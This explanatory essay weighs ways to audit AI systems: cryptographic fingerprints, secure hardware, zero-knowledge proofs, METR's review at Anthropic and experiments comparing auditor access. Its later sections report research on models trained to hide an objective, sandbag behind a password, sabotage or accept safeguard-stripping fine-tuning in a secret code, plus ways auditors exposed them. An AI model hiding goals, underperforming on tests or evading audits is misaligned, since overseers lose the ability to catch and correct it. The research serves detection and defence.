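Developers sometimes object that even the first two rows would help people game the system. This depends on what the system measures. If applicants learn that clearing old debts raises their score, some will do so, which makes them better customers. If they learn that the scorer favors a certain phrase in the "reason for loan" box, they will all type it, and the phrase will no longer help the bank distinguish between applicants.

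Some legal scholars would base disclosure requirements partly on a system's errors. If a bank's credit scorer wrongly refused far more good borrowers from one group than from another, or if nearly all its mistakes went in the same direction, the bank would have to disclose more unless it could justify its secrecy. They reason that a company can use a trade-secret claim to hide a poor design as well as to protect an investment. To apply such a rule, a regulator would need reliable error rates, either from the bank or from its own tests.

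### A fingerprint of the model and the data

None of these arrangements proves that the auditor has the right files. To prove that, the developer can use a cryptographic commitment, which binds the developer to a file's current contents without revealing them.

Suppose the bank wants to commit to the four weights in its loan scorer. In a toy version, it picks a secret random number, say 8,341, as a starting total. For each weight in turn, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the weight, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 10,007. With weights of 500, 2, −40 and 5, the total goes from 8,341 to 8,896, then 5,589, 3,100 and 6,042. The bank publishes 6,042 on March 1 as the model's fingerprint and keeps the weights and the starting number secret.

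In May the auditor visits the bank, receives the weights and the starting number, and repeats the arithmetic. If the bank has swapped in a model with a missed-payment penalty of 25 instead of 40, the result is 6,507, and the auditor knows that this isn't the March model. Kushe's problem of finding the version behind an old decision is easier if the bank publishes a new fingerprint every time it retrains.

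A dishonest bank could cheat this toy scheme by trying other starting numbers until the new weights also gave 6,042. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible results and scrambles its input so well that nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. The secret number keeps rivals from guessing the weights. Without it, a rival who could narrow each of the four weights to 1,000 plausible values would have a trillion combinations to try, which would take about 17 minutes on a computer that checked a billion a second.

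The bank can commit to its 100,000 loan records in a way that lets it reveal a few at a time. It fingerprints each record, then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one remains, after 17 rounds. To prove that a record belongs to the set, the bank shows it along with 17 other fingerprints, and the auditor uses them to recalculate the final fingerprint. An auditor who picks 500 records at random can then check their labels without seeing the other 99,500. The bank cannot replace unfavorable records after it learns which ones the auditor has picked.

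A fingerprint does not prove that the contents are true, since the bank can commit to a mislabeled loan. The bank can also commit to a good model and use a different one. For a simple scorer, the auditor can catch this by collecting scores that real applicants received and recalculating them with the committed weights. If 300 randomly chosen scores all match, then by the 3/n bound, fewer than 1 percent of all scores differ from what the committed model would give. This check is harder with a chatbot, which may answer the same question in different words each time.

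### Did this data produce this model?

The bank could also commit to a tidy dataset and train its model on a messier one. For the loan scorer, the auditor can check for this by running the training code on the committed records and seeing whether it produces the committed weights. Retraining a large language model would cost too much.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check that takes less computation, called proof of training data. The developer keeps a full history of the training: the code, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. The auditor picks a few stretches between checkpoints, repeats only those, and compares the results with the saved weights. Small differences are normal because processors don't always round numbers the same way. The developer must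 also commit to the source of its random numbers in advance, so it can't choose convenient ones later.

A second test covers stretches of training that the auditor does not rerun. A model is usually a little better at predicting text it was just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the developer says the model was trained on a set of encyclopedia articles just before a checkpoint, but the checkpoint shows no such advantage on them, the developer may have used other data.

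These tests caught every attack known from earlier research, in experiments that mainly used a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2. They detect large lies more reliably than small ones. If a training run has 100 stretches, an auditor can repeat five of them with about 5 percent of the original computation. But if the developer slipped extra documents into a single stretch, the auditor has only a 5 percent chance of repeating that one. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and that many would fit easily into one stretch.

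The auditor also needs the data, code and weights to repeat any of the training, so proof of training data doesn't keep the evidence secret, although it helps to show that the evidence is genuine. The developer would still want a reading room or an equivalent.

### Secure hardware

Some processors keep a program and its data encrypted in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read them. The processor also takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Engineers call this signed statement an attestation.

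In an audit of the loan scorer, the bank and the auditor would first inspect the small program that runs the model on the test applications and agree on what it may release, such as the approval rate for each group. The bank would then load its encrypted weights, and the auditor would load the encrypted applications. The attestation shows that the program they inspected is the one that ran. The auditor doesn't see the weights, and the bank doesn't learn which applications the auditor used, so it can't tune the model to pass them.

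The processor does the same calculations as usual, so large models typically slow down by only a few percent. But both sides must trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In the TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with this kind of protection. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer would have if the server were in its building, so the two sides might prefer a data center that neither controls.

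### Zero-knowledge audits

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It lets someone check that a calculation on hidden numbers gave a stated result, without revealing anything else about those numbers.

These proofs are practical partly because checking an answer can take much less work than producing it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. To check a claimed answer, a checker can make a list of 10,000 random numbers, multiply the second table by the list, and multiply the first table by the result. The checker then multiplies the claimed answer by the same list and compares the two results. This takes 300 million multiplications, and if even one number in the answer is wrong, the results will almost certainly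 differ. Zero-knowledge systems apply checks of this kind to numbers that the developer has committed to and the auditor never sees.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) used such proofs for a complete audit procedure, ZkAudit, in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. It has three steps:

1. The developer publishes fingerprints of its dataset and its weights.
2. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that training on the committed dataset produced the committed weights.
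3. When an auditor asks a question about the data or the model, such as whether a certain photograph is in the dataset, the developer calculates the answer privately and publishes it with a proof that it is correct.

ZkAudit protects secrets and shows that the evidence is authentic, but the developer has to reveal the model's architecture, meaning the number and type of its layers. The researchers tried it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. A proof has to cover all the arithmetic done in training, and a large language model requires vastly more of it than these systems do.

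The answers can also reveal secrets. Anyone who knows the exact scores of four well-chosen applicants can solve for the loan scorer's four weights, however good the proofs are. And auditors get answers only to the questions they ask. The reviewer who noticed that the bank's training file held 112,000 loans instead of 100,000 may have done so by chance while reading it. With ZkAudit, that reviewer would have had to think to ask for the number of loans.

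Proofs about a model's answers have advanced faster than proofs about its training. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presented a version of the DeepSeek language model whose calculations an outsider can check without seeing its weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model with a fingerprint and then prove that each response came from that model. If an auditor's report includes the fingerprint, customers can check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

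The prototype works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, it handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 processor and needs 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally. The provider spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, once per model. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a customer's computer can check it in about 17 seconds.

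Proving answers this way could be practical for an audit. At 110 tokens a second, one processor could prove the answers to 10,000 test questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 26 hours. Proving every customer's answer would take at least 72 times as many processors as a company uses to generate the answers. The company could instead commit to all its answers and let the auditor choose one in 1,000 at random for proof, which would add about 7 percent to its computation. If 3,000 randomly chosen answers all had valid proofs, the 3/n bound would put the share of answers from another model below 1 in 1,000.

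FlashProve is still a prototype. Anthropic does not promise that the research paper, the formally proved protocol and the working code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The team used formal methods on the software that checks proofs but not on the software that produces them. A mistake in the software that produces proofs shouldn't make a sound checker accept a false one, but it could leak information about the weights. The test used Llama, whose weights are public, so it put no real secrets at risk.

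Speeds from different projects are hard to compare. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. That figure is for a single processor core, and the preprint does not describe its experiments, so the ratio of the two speeds is not a reliable measure of progress. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) offers a check that was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on Llama 2 7B but gives weaker guarantees.

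| Method | What it shows | What the auditor sees | Extra computation | Largest model mentioned here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The file has not changed since the developer committed to it | Whatever the developer opens | Very little | Any size |
| Secure hardware | An agreed program produced the result | The agreed results | Usually a few percent | Any that fits on the hardware |
| Proof of training data | The training history is broadly as stated | Data, code and weights | A repeat of some stretches of training | 124 million weights in the main tests |
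| ZkAudit | The committed data produced the committed model, and an answer about them is correct | The answer and the architecture | Too much for large language models | Image classifiers |
| FlashProve | A committed model gave a particular answer | The answer and its proof | 72 to 94 times | 400 billion weights |

### Inspecting code without publishing it

Developers can also use all of these arrangements for source code. In 2017, Kroll and colleagues proposed that organizations commit to their decision rules in advance and later prove they applied them, without making the rules public.

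The bank could fingerprint its source code every time it releases a new version. In a reading room, an auditor would read the code, check its fingerprint, build the program from it, and compare the result with the program on the bank's servers. If the two are identical, the auditor has read the code that scores real applicants. For this to work, the bank has to make sure the same source code produces exactly the same program every time, which takes some effort. The auditor could also run a code-reviewing model on secure hardware and let only its list of suspected faults leave the machine. Such a review might have found the brackets that applied a penalty to a model's reasoning as well as its answer.

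This weakens the argument that a regulator must choose between seeing the code and protecting trade secrets. CCIA's examples of theft come from a system of mandatory disclosure to a government, which is much riskier than letting one expert read the code on the company's own computers. Some risk remains, because an expert can remember a clever method and later work for a competitor. The parties can reduce this risk with a temporary ban on such jobs, although a strict ban might deter good auditors. A government would still need the legal power to demand the inspection.

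### METR's work inside Anthropic

METR wants developers to open much more than their models to scrutiny. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that they work with METR on three analyses. The first would examine incidents inside the company and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehavior. The second would assess whether the company's own AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. The third would measure how much AI is speeding up the company's progress.

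An evaluator would need unusual evidence for the first two, such as transcripts of what the agents did and checkpoints from different stages of training. Suppose an agent deletes its activity logs in March, then stops after further training in April. It may have improved or may have learned to tell when people are watching. An evaluator with only the April model cannot compare it with the March version.

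METR has tried the third analysis at Anthropic, and the result shows how much an intermediary can tell the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

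METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Much of the evidence for this conclusion is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

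The public evidence leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. A reader who wants to know why METR settled on "about twice" has to trust its judgment of the hidden evidence, and METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

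That trust depends partly on METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier project with several companies, METR acknowledged that its reliance on good relationships with them affected its decisions, including how readily it contested redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, though it stood by its conclusions.

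METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. After reading a private version of the company's August 2026 risk report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that. This disagreement does not answer Gyges's point about access, though, because a company that disliked such findings could decline to host the next assessment.

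A more independent evaluator would not solve every problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so standards cannot develop if the evidence stays private and outsiders must rely on an evaluator's opinion. Secrecy does less damage when the method is settled. For example, two auditors who apply the four-fifths rule to the same hiring records, divided in the same way, will get the same ratio, and a reader can understand it without seeing the records. But evaluators might read the same internal documents at Anthropic and reach different conclusions about the pace of its research.

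Anthropic could give a second evaluator the same redacted evidence and let both evaluators publish their conclusions separately. METR could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its unredacted report. The secrets would stay hidden, but if a court or regulator later obtained the full text, they could check that nobody had changed the report.

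## Which kinds of access find more problems?

Protecting a developer's secrets during an audit takes effort and leaves some risk of leaks, so a regulator has reason to require access to weights, data or code only if that access helps auditors find problems they would otherwise miss.

### Two views of black-box testing

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit, partly because it slows the search for failures. For example, an auditor might look for tiny changes to a photograph that would fool an image classifier. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. An auditor who can only query the classifier can change one number at a time and see how the score changes, which takes about 150,000 queries. If the auditor also has the weights, they can calculate the effect of every number at once, with about as much computation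 as a few queries.

Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 by first doing this kind of calculation on an open model, whose weights they could see. The same attacks then worked on the closed models. Outside auditors can therefore get some of the benefits of white-box access without having it, though an attack made for one model may fail on another.

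Access to a model's weights also lets an auditor train the model further. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them, and an auditor can fine-tune the model to find out how much of that knowledge remains. This matters if the weights might leak or if customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

Casper and colleagues also think internal access can provide better evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose a developer says its chatbot doesn't adapt its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor can collect thousands of answers that show no such bias, but the next one might. Stronger evidence than any number of unbiased answers would be that nothing in the model's internal activity differed between the two groups, because the model would then have no basis for treating them differently. This evidence is hard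 to get, though, since an auditor who finds no difference may have used a tool too crude to detect one.

Information about development helps auditors decide what to test for. If the developer's human raters came from an unrepresentative group, for example, the auditor can test for that group's biases. Casper and colleagues value source code mainly because it saves time. An auditor who wants to fine-tune a model can use the developer's program and settings, which may have taken weeks to get right.

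Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor's first need is to query the finished model. The training data, the training method and the model's architecture each leave many possible models, which may behave differently. Suppose two formulas fit the bank's old loans equally well:

Model A: score = 500 + 2 × income in thousands − 40 × missed payments + 5 × years at address

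Model B: score = 500 + 2.5 × income in thousands − 40 × missed payments + 2 × years at address

An applicant who earns 20,000, has missed no payments and has lived at the same address for one year scores 545 under model A and 552 under model B. With a cut-off of 550, only model B approves the loan. A reviewer could not tell from the loan records which model the bank uses, but could find out by submitting this applicant's details to the bank's model once.

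Cen and Alur still see a use for other evidence. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists did not find until 2019 that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news. If the training procedure had been audited earlier, the company might have had to justify that weight. An auditor could not have learned from the weight alone how much misinformation people saw.

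Queries also let an auditor reuse the same test applications after a developer replaces its model, and make up applicants to test cases that have not yet come up. Software can score thousands of applications on demand, while members of a human hiring committee can misreport whom they would hire. But Cen and Alur go too far when they say the results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road, and some language models can recognize when they are being tested. Cen and Alur leave the problem of manipulated audits to future work.

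One way to decide how much access an audit needs beyond queries is to treat the audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption about whether the tool complies. The choice of presumption can reverse the result. In the retailer's hiring audit, the 95 percent interval for the impact ratio ran from about 0.62 to 0.91. That range includes 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule, so the tool passes if the law presumes that it meets the rule and fails if the law presumes that it breaks it. An employer therefore benefits from handing over as little data as possible under the first presumption, and from handing over more under the second.

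Casper and colleagues agree with Cen and Alur that queries are sometimes not enough, so they disagree less than their main claims suggest. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever a system calls for more scrutiny. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process. For New York's hiring law, which concerns selection rates, they doubt that an auditor needs more than queries and a realistic set of applicants. Queries measure averages like these well but are much worse at finding the rare failures and hidden abilities that worry Casper and colleagues.

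### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors with different kinds of access could find a fault the researchers had planted. They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, which are programs that grade a model's answers during training. They made up 52 biases for these programs, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained Claude on invented documents describing them. Then they trained it to exploit the biases and to hide that it did so.

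Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and failed to uncover the objective despite extensive efforts.

This result is suggestive, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the API team. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success does not show which they needed.

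Other evidence favors access to training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success in the game relied heavily on the samples of training data. Researchers later withheld the data and gave an automated auditor a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026) reports that the auditor found the objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, four to five times as often as with the comparison methods. But an auditor with the training documents can find the same problem in seconds with a keyword search. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also warns that the tool's sentences can include guesses that go beyond the internal activity, and recommends treating them as hypotheses.

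The training data in this experiment was unusually helpful because it described the biases. When a model picks up a bad objective by accident, its training data probably won't describe that objective.

Some prompts also worked. The model had learned to keep its secret when it answered as an assistant, but it sometimes revealed it when auditors made it write the user's next message. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that this exposed information about the biases in 1.2 percent of the original experiment's samples, while asking the model to complete a sentence about "the assistant" did so in 11.4 percent. Both methods almost always failed on their copy of the model, which they built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B and trained to resist questioning. They found an internal signal that appeared when the copy exploited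 a bias, but they were unsure whether it would have led a team to the objective.

### Automated auditors

An AI auditor can start the same audit from scratch many times, which human teams cannot do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that questions a model, searches its training data and inspects its internal activity. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to stick to its first theory, so Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. Data searches and internal inspection were both key to finding the objective. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same auditing game, so it may do worse on other models.

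Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested queries and training data separately. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a dishonest customer can remove the model's safeguards with examples that each look harmless. The researchers collected eight attacks of this kind and five honest fine-tuning jobs. They had Claude Sonnet 4 audit each one 20 times with each set of tools, giving a risk score each time. The table shows how many audits of attacks scored above the threshold when it was set to produce a given share of false alarms on honest jobs.

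| What the auditor could use | Detected, 1% false alarms | Detected, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful questions | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Queries and training data | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Queries, training data and harmful questions adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
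| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run programs | 56.2% | 60.1% |

One attack shows why it helps to have access to both the training data and the model. The customer had taught the model to answer harmful questions written in a secret code, so the model looked safe when an auditor asked in plain English. After reading three training examples, the auditor worked out the code, used it to ask how to make a bomb, and got an answer, which confirmed that the danger was real. Training data was less useful when the customer had hidden a few bad examples among many good ones, or had trained the model on number sequences written by a misaligned model.

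Small differences in the middle column mean little, because each row includes only 100 audits of honest jobs and a single false alarm can move the threshold. For example, another combination of tools detected 4.2 percent of attacks with 1 percent false alarms and 59.5 percent with 5 percent. Still, queries alone were weak in both columns. These auditors also had an easier task than someone reviewing a large model's main training data, because a fine-tuning dataset is far smaller.

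Access to weights made less difference in a larger test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) chose 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behavior into four models, using a different method for each, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

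With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best three tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, for example by having the target continue raw text instead of answering a question. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that used the weights raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the strongest training against confession, the same tools lowered the average by almost 4 percentage points. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group of models, which had this stronger training and had learned their behavior from example conversations.

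One planted behavior was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. None of the weight-based tools helped the agent find it. But when a tool made the model write messages as a user, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to test how the model treated such people and to identify the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 audits. Internal inspection helped with another model, which was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent identified that behavior in 1 of 16 audits using ordinary chat, 8 using a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model, and 15 using one of the prompting tools.

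These results weaken the claim that white-box access always leads to a better audit, but they don't refute Casper and colleagues, because an auditor with weights can still send every query a black-box auditor can. The agent did worse because some tools distracted it. One tool meant to make models more honest often made them report faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent. A regulator that obtains a model's weights therefore also needs people or software that can separate useful signals from noise. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may narrow the gap.

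Some of AuditBench's "black-box" tools also require more than a chat window. An auditor must be able to choose the first words of the model's answer, or give the model text without the usual markers for user and assistant. A law that guarantees only black-box access may not give auditors these options unless it specifies them.

The planted behaviors may also be poor stand-ins for real ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether the results apply to behavior that arises naturally.

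### Hidden abilities and open sabotage

Sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on tests, is harder still to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest at the AI Security Institute in which one team built five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits such as using double negatives.

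A second team spent up to 160 person-hours querying five models and probing their internal activity. It classified one correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models. Up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models helped it catch the sandbagger it had missed, which raised its score to two out of five, the same as it would have got by accusing every model.

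Further training was much better at revealing ability than at proving deceit. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it also improved some honest models. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon may not need to know whether it was hiding that ability. The AI Security Institute notes that outside testers are not always allowed to train a model, and that this method may not work for open-ended tasks where a perfect answer is hard to demonstrate.

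Querying a model finds more problems when the model doesn't conceal them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to conceal the sabotage, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher reviewed the most suspicious ones and correctly classified all five models within two hours. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs, because many milder problems obscured the clear examples of sabotage.

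An auditor's skill and tools can matter a great deal even when access stays the same. In an experiment with 71 auditors described in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 11 of 248 prompts (4.4 percent) exposed a failure when people worked alone, compared with 51 of 310 (16.5 percent) when they had AI help. Still, 35 of the auditors found no failures, with or without AI help.

### The missing comparison with source code

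None of these experiments tested source code inspection. Casper and colleagues list code among the evidence an auditor should have, but they do not measure how many faults it reveals. They report that Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and they call this claim unsubstantiated. The experiments support neither Google's claim nor the claim that an audit without code will miss most faults.

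Nobody can infer the answer from how well the other methods did, either. The researchers planted these faults mainly through training data, so for most of the models, someone who read the training program would have found nothing unusual. The hidden-objective model may be an exception, because its training included reinforcement learning, and the rules that rewarded it for exploiting biases could have revealed the objective. The researchers didn't plant the kinds of faults that code reveals well, such as a counter that overflows or a route around a safety filter.

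Researchers could run a fairer test on copies of one complete system, such as the loan scorer with its website and staff. One copy might confuse monthly and yearly income, another might have learned from mislabeled loans, and a third might respond to a hidden trigger. Some copies should have no fault, so researchers can count false alarms. Each auditor would get one kind of access and the same amount of time. The researchers would need about 58 audits with each kind of access to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50 percent and 25 percent. That many audits would be hard to arrange with human experts but feasible with AI auditors.

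### Which method suits which fault

Without such a test, an auditor has to choose methods by where a fault is likely to be. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence for each method, not measured detection rates. Here, a contextual audit includes queries, logs and interviews, and weight access includes permission to train the model further.

| Fault | Contextual audit | Data review | Weight access | Code inspection |
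|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outcomes | Good: the auditor can compare results for real groups of people | Partial: thin coverage or a poor target is a warning, but the model may still be fair | Partial: four weights are easy to interpret, billions are not | Poor: code shows which inputs the model receives, but not what it learned from them |
| Bad data | Partial: tests reveal bad predictions unless the test records share the mistake | Good: the auditor can check labels and coverage against other records | Poor: a weight learned from a wrong label looks like any other | Poor: code names the data file but does not show whether its contents are true |
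| Coding error | Partial: ordinary use exposes common errors but seldom rare ones | Poor: a program can mishandle accurate records | Poor: an error in the running code leaves the weights unchanged | Good: a reader can follow units, blank fields and counters, though experts miss some errors |
| Deliberate deception | Partial: records of real use may contradict test results | Partial: the data may contain the examples that taught the behavior | Partial: further training can restore hidden abilities, but it may improve honest models too | Good for a rule that programmers wrote, poor for behavior the model learned |
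| Hidden trigger | Poor: the auditor is unlikely to try the right input by chance | Partial: the trigger may be in the data, but a few hundred documents are easy to miss | Partial: inspection may find signs of a trigger, but some backdoors stay hidden even then | Good for a written condition, poor for a trigger in the weights |
| Failed safeguard | Good: testers can attack the complete system as its users would | Poor: examples used to train a filter do not show how it handles new attacks | Good: the auditor can build stronger attacks and look for abilities behind the refusals | Partial: code reveals routes that skip the filter, but not how well the filter works |
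| Misuse by staff | Good: logs and interviews show whether people ignore warnings or abuse their access | Poor: training records usually predate the misuse | Poor: careful and careless staff use the same weights | Partial: code shows who has permission to do what and which actions the system records |

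## What does each approach cost?

Besides the auditor's fee, an audit requires computing power and the developer's staff time, may delay a release, and can expose confidential information. These burdens fall on different people. For example, a bank might pay its own engineers to assemble 100,000 loan records for a reviewer, but its borrowers would suffer most if the records leaked.

### Published prices and staffing

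The lowest public prices are for the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring tools. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) reports that independent auditors generally charge $1,500 to $2,000 for one tool, while complex jobs at large firms reach the low to mid five figures. Langley's own company charges $1,950, so it has an interest in presenting that price as normal, and most of its competitors don't publish their prices. In SHRM's *AI bias audits are coming*, PandoLogic, a hiring-technology company, said an audit by the firm it used costs $20,000 to $75,000.

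Scope probably explains much of this difference. EU officials assumed a rate of €1,000 to €2,000 a day for audits of companies' quality systems, and at that rate $1,950 buys a day or two of an auditor's time. An auditor can calculate impact ratios from a tidy spreadsheet in that time, but cannot also watch recruiters at work and trace missing applicants.

The EU day rate comes from the cost estimates for the AI Act in the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. Officials expected a developer to spend €6,000 to €7,000 once to make a high-risk application comply, plus €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs. Verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, or about two to five days at €1,500 a day.

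Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, based their cost estimates for the Commission on the time each task would take. SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act compliance cost statistics*, a secondary source, puts the total for the same five requirements at €29,277 a year per model, including €10,733 for robustness and accuracy but only €2,763 for training data. These are developers' costs for a typical system, so they are a poor guide to the price of reviewing billions of documents.

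The largest dispute is over the cost of quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to control how it builds and checks its products. CEPS (2021), the think tank that led the Commission's study, estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation warned in a critical study that a small business could face total costs of up to €400,000, roughly the top of that range plus a year's maintenance. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff replied that counting the cost of a quality system would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had one. Each side is right about some companies, since a medical device maker can extend the system it has, while a start-up selling its first loan scorer may have to build one.

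Later industry figures are higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which opposes the Act in its present form, cites a 2025 German AI Association study that puts the cost of certification above €200,000. That is more than 25 times the highest official estimate for verification, though the two figures may not cover the same work. Invoices will provide better evidence after the high-risk requirements start to apply in December 2027.

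The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, already requires yearly audits of the largest platforms and search engines. Each company agrees its fee privately with its auditor, but the European Commission publishes its own supervision costs. In 2025 it spent €42.56 million and used the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff to supervise 24 services (*Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026), or about €1.8 million and nearly six people per service. This work ranges from illegal products to the protection of children.

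The price of a single inspection is closer to what an AI regulator would need to know. A draft estimate in the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Digital Services Act* (2020) put the price at €50,000 to €300,000. That would cover one employee for four months to two years at the Commission's average staff cost in 2025, about €153,000 a year.

For general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated compliance costs at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build the model. The estimate was deliberately high. It assumed five full-time staff for three months (about 65 person-weeks), San Francisco salaries, and a second outside evaluation after the model failed the first. METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic took less work, about 28 person-weeks. However, outsiders and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours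 attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and even 3,000 hours is 75 person-weeks. Testing one leading model's safeguards can therefore take more work than the 2023 estimate allowed for all compliance.

Computing costs much less than this labor when the test consists of short questions. If 10,000 answers average 1,000 tokens each and a million tokens cost €20, the bill is €200. Proving every answer cryptographically would multiply that bill by more than 70, to over €14,000. Tests in which an agent works for hours on each task also cost far more than short questions.

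### Is an audit cheaper without the code?

Dorobantu, Ostmann and Hitrova argue in their chapter for Borchert and Winters that reading source code may be the cheaper and easier way to assess whether software is lawful, even when a regulator could get the answer by other means. They give no figures, but the loan scorer shows when they are likely to be right.

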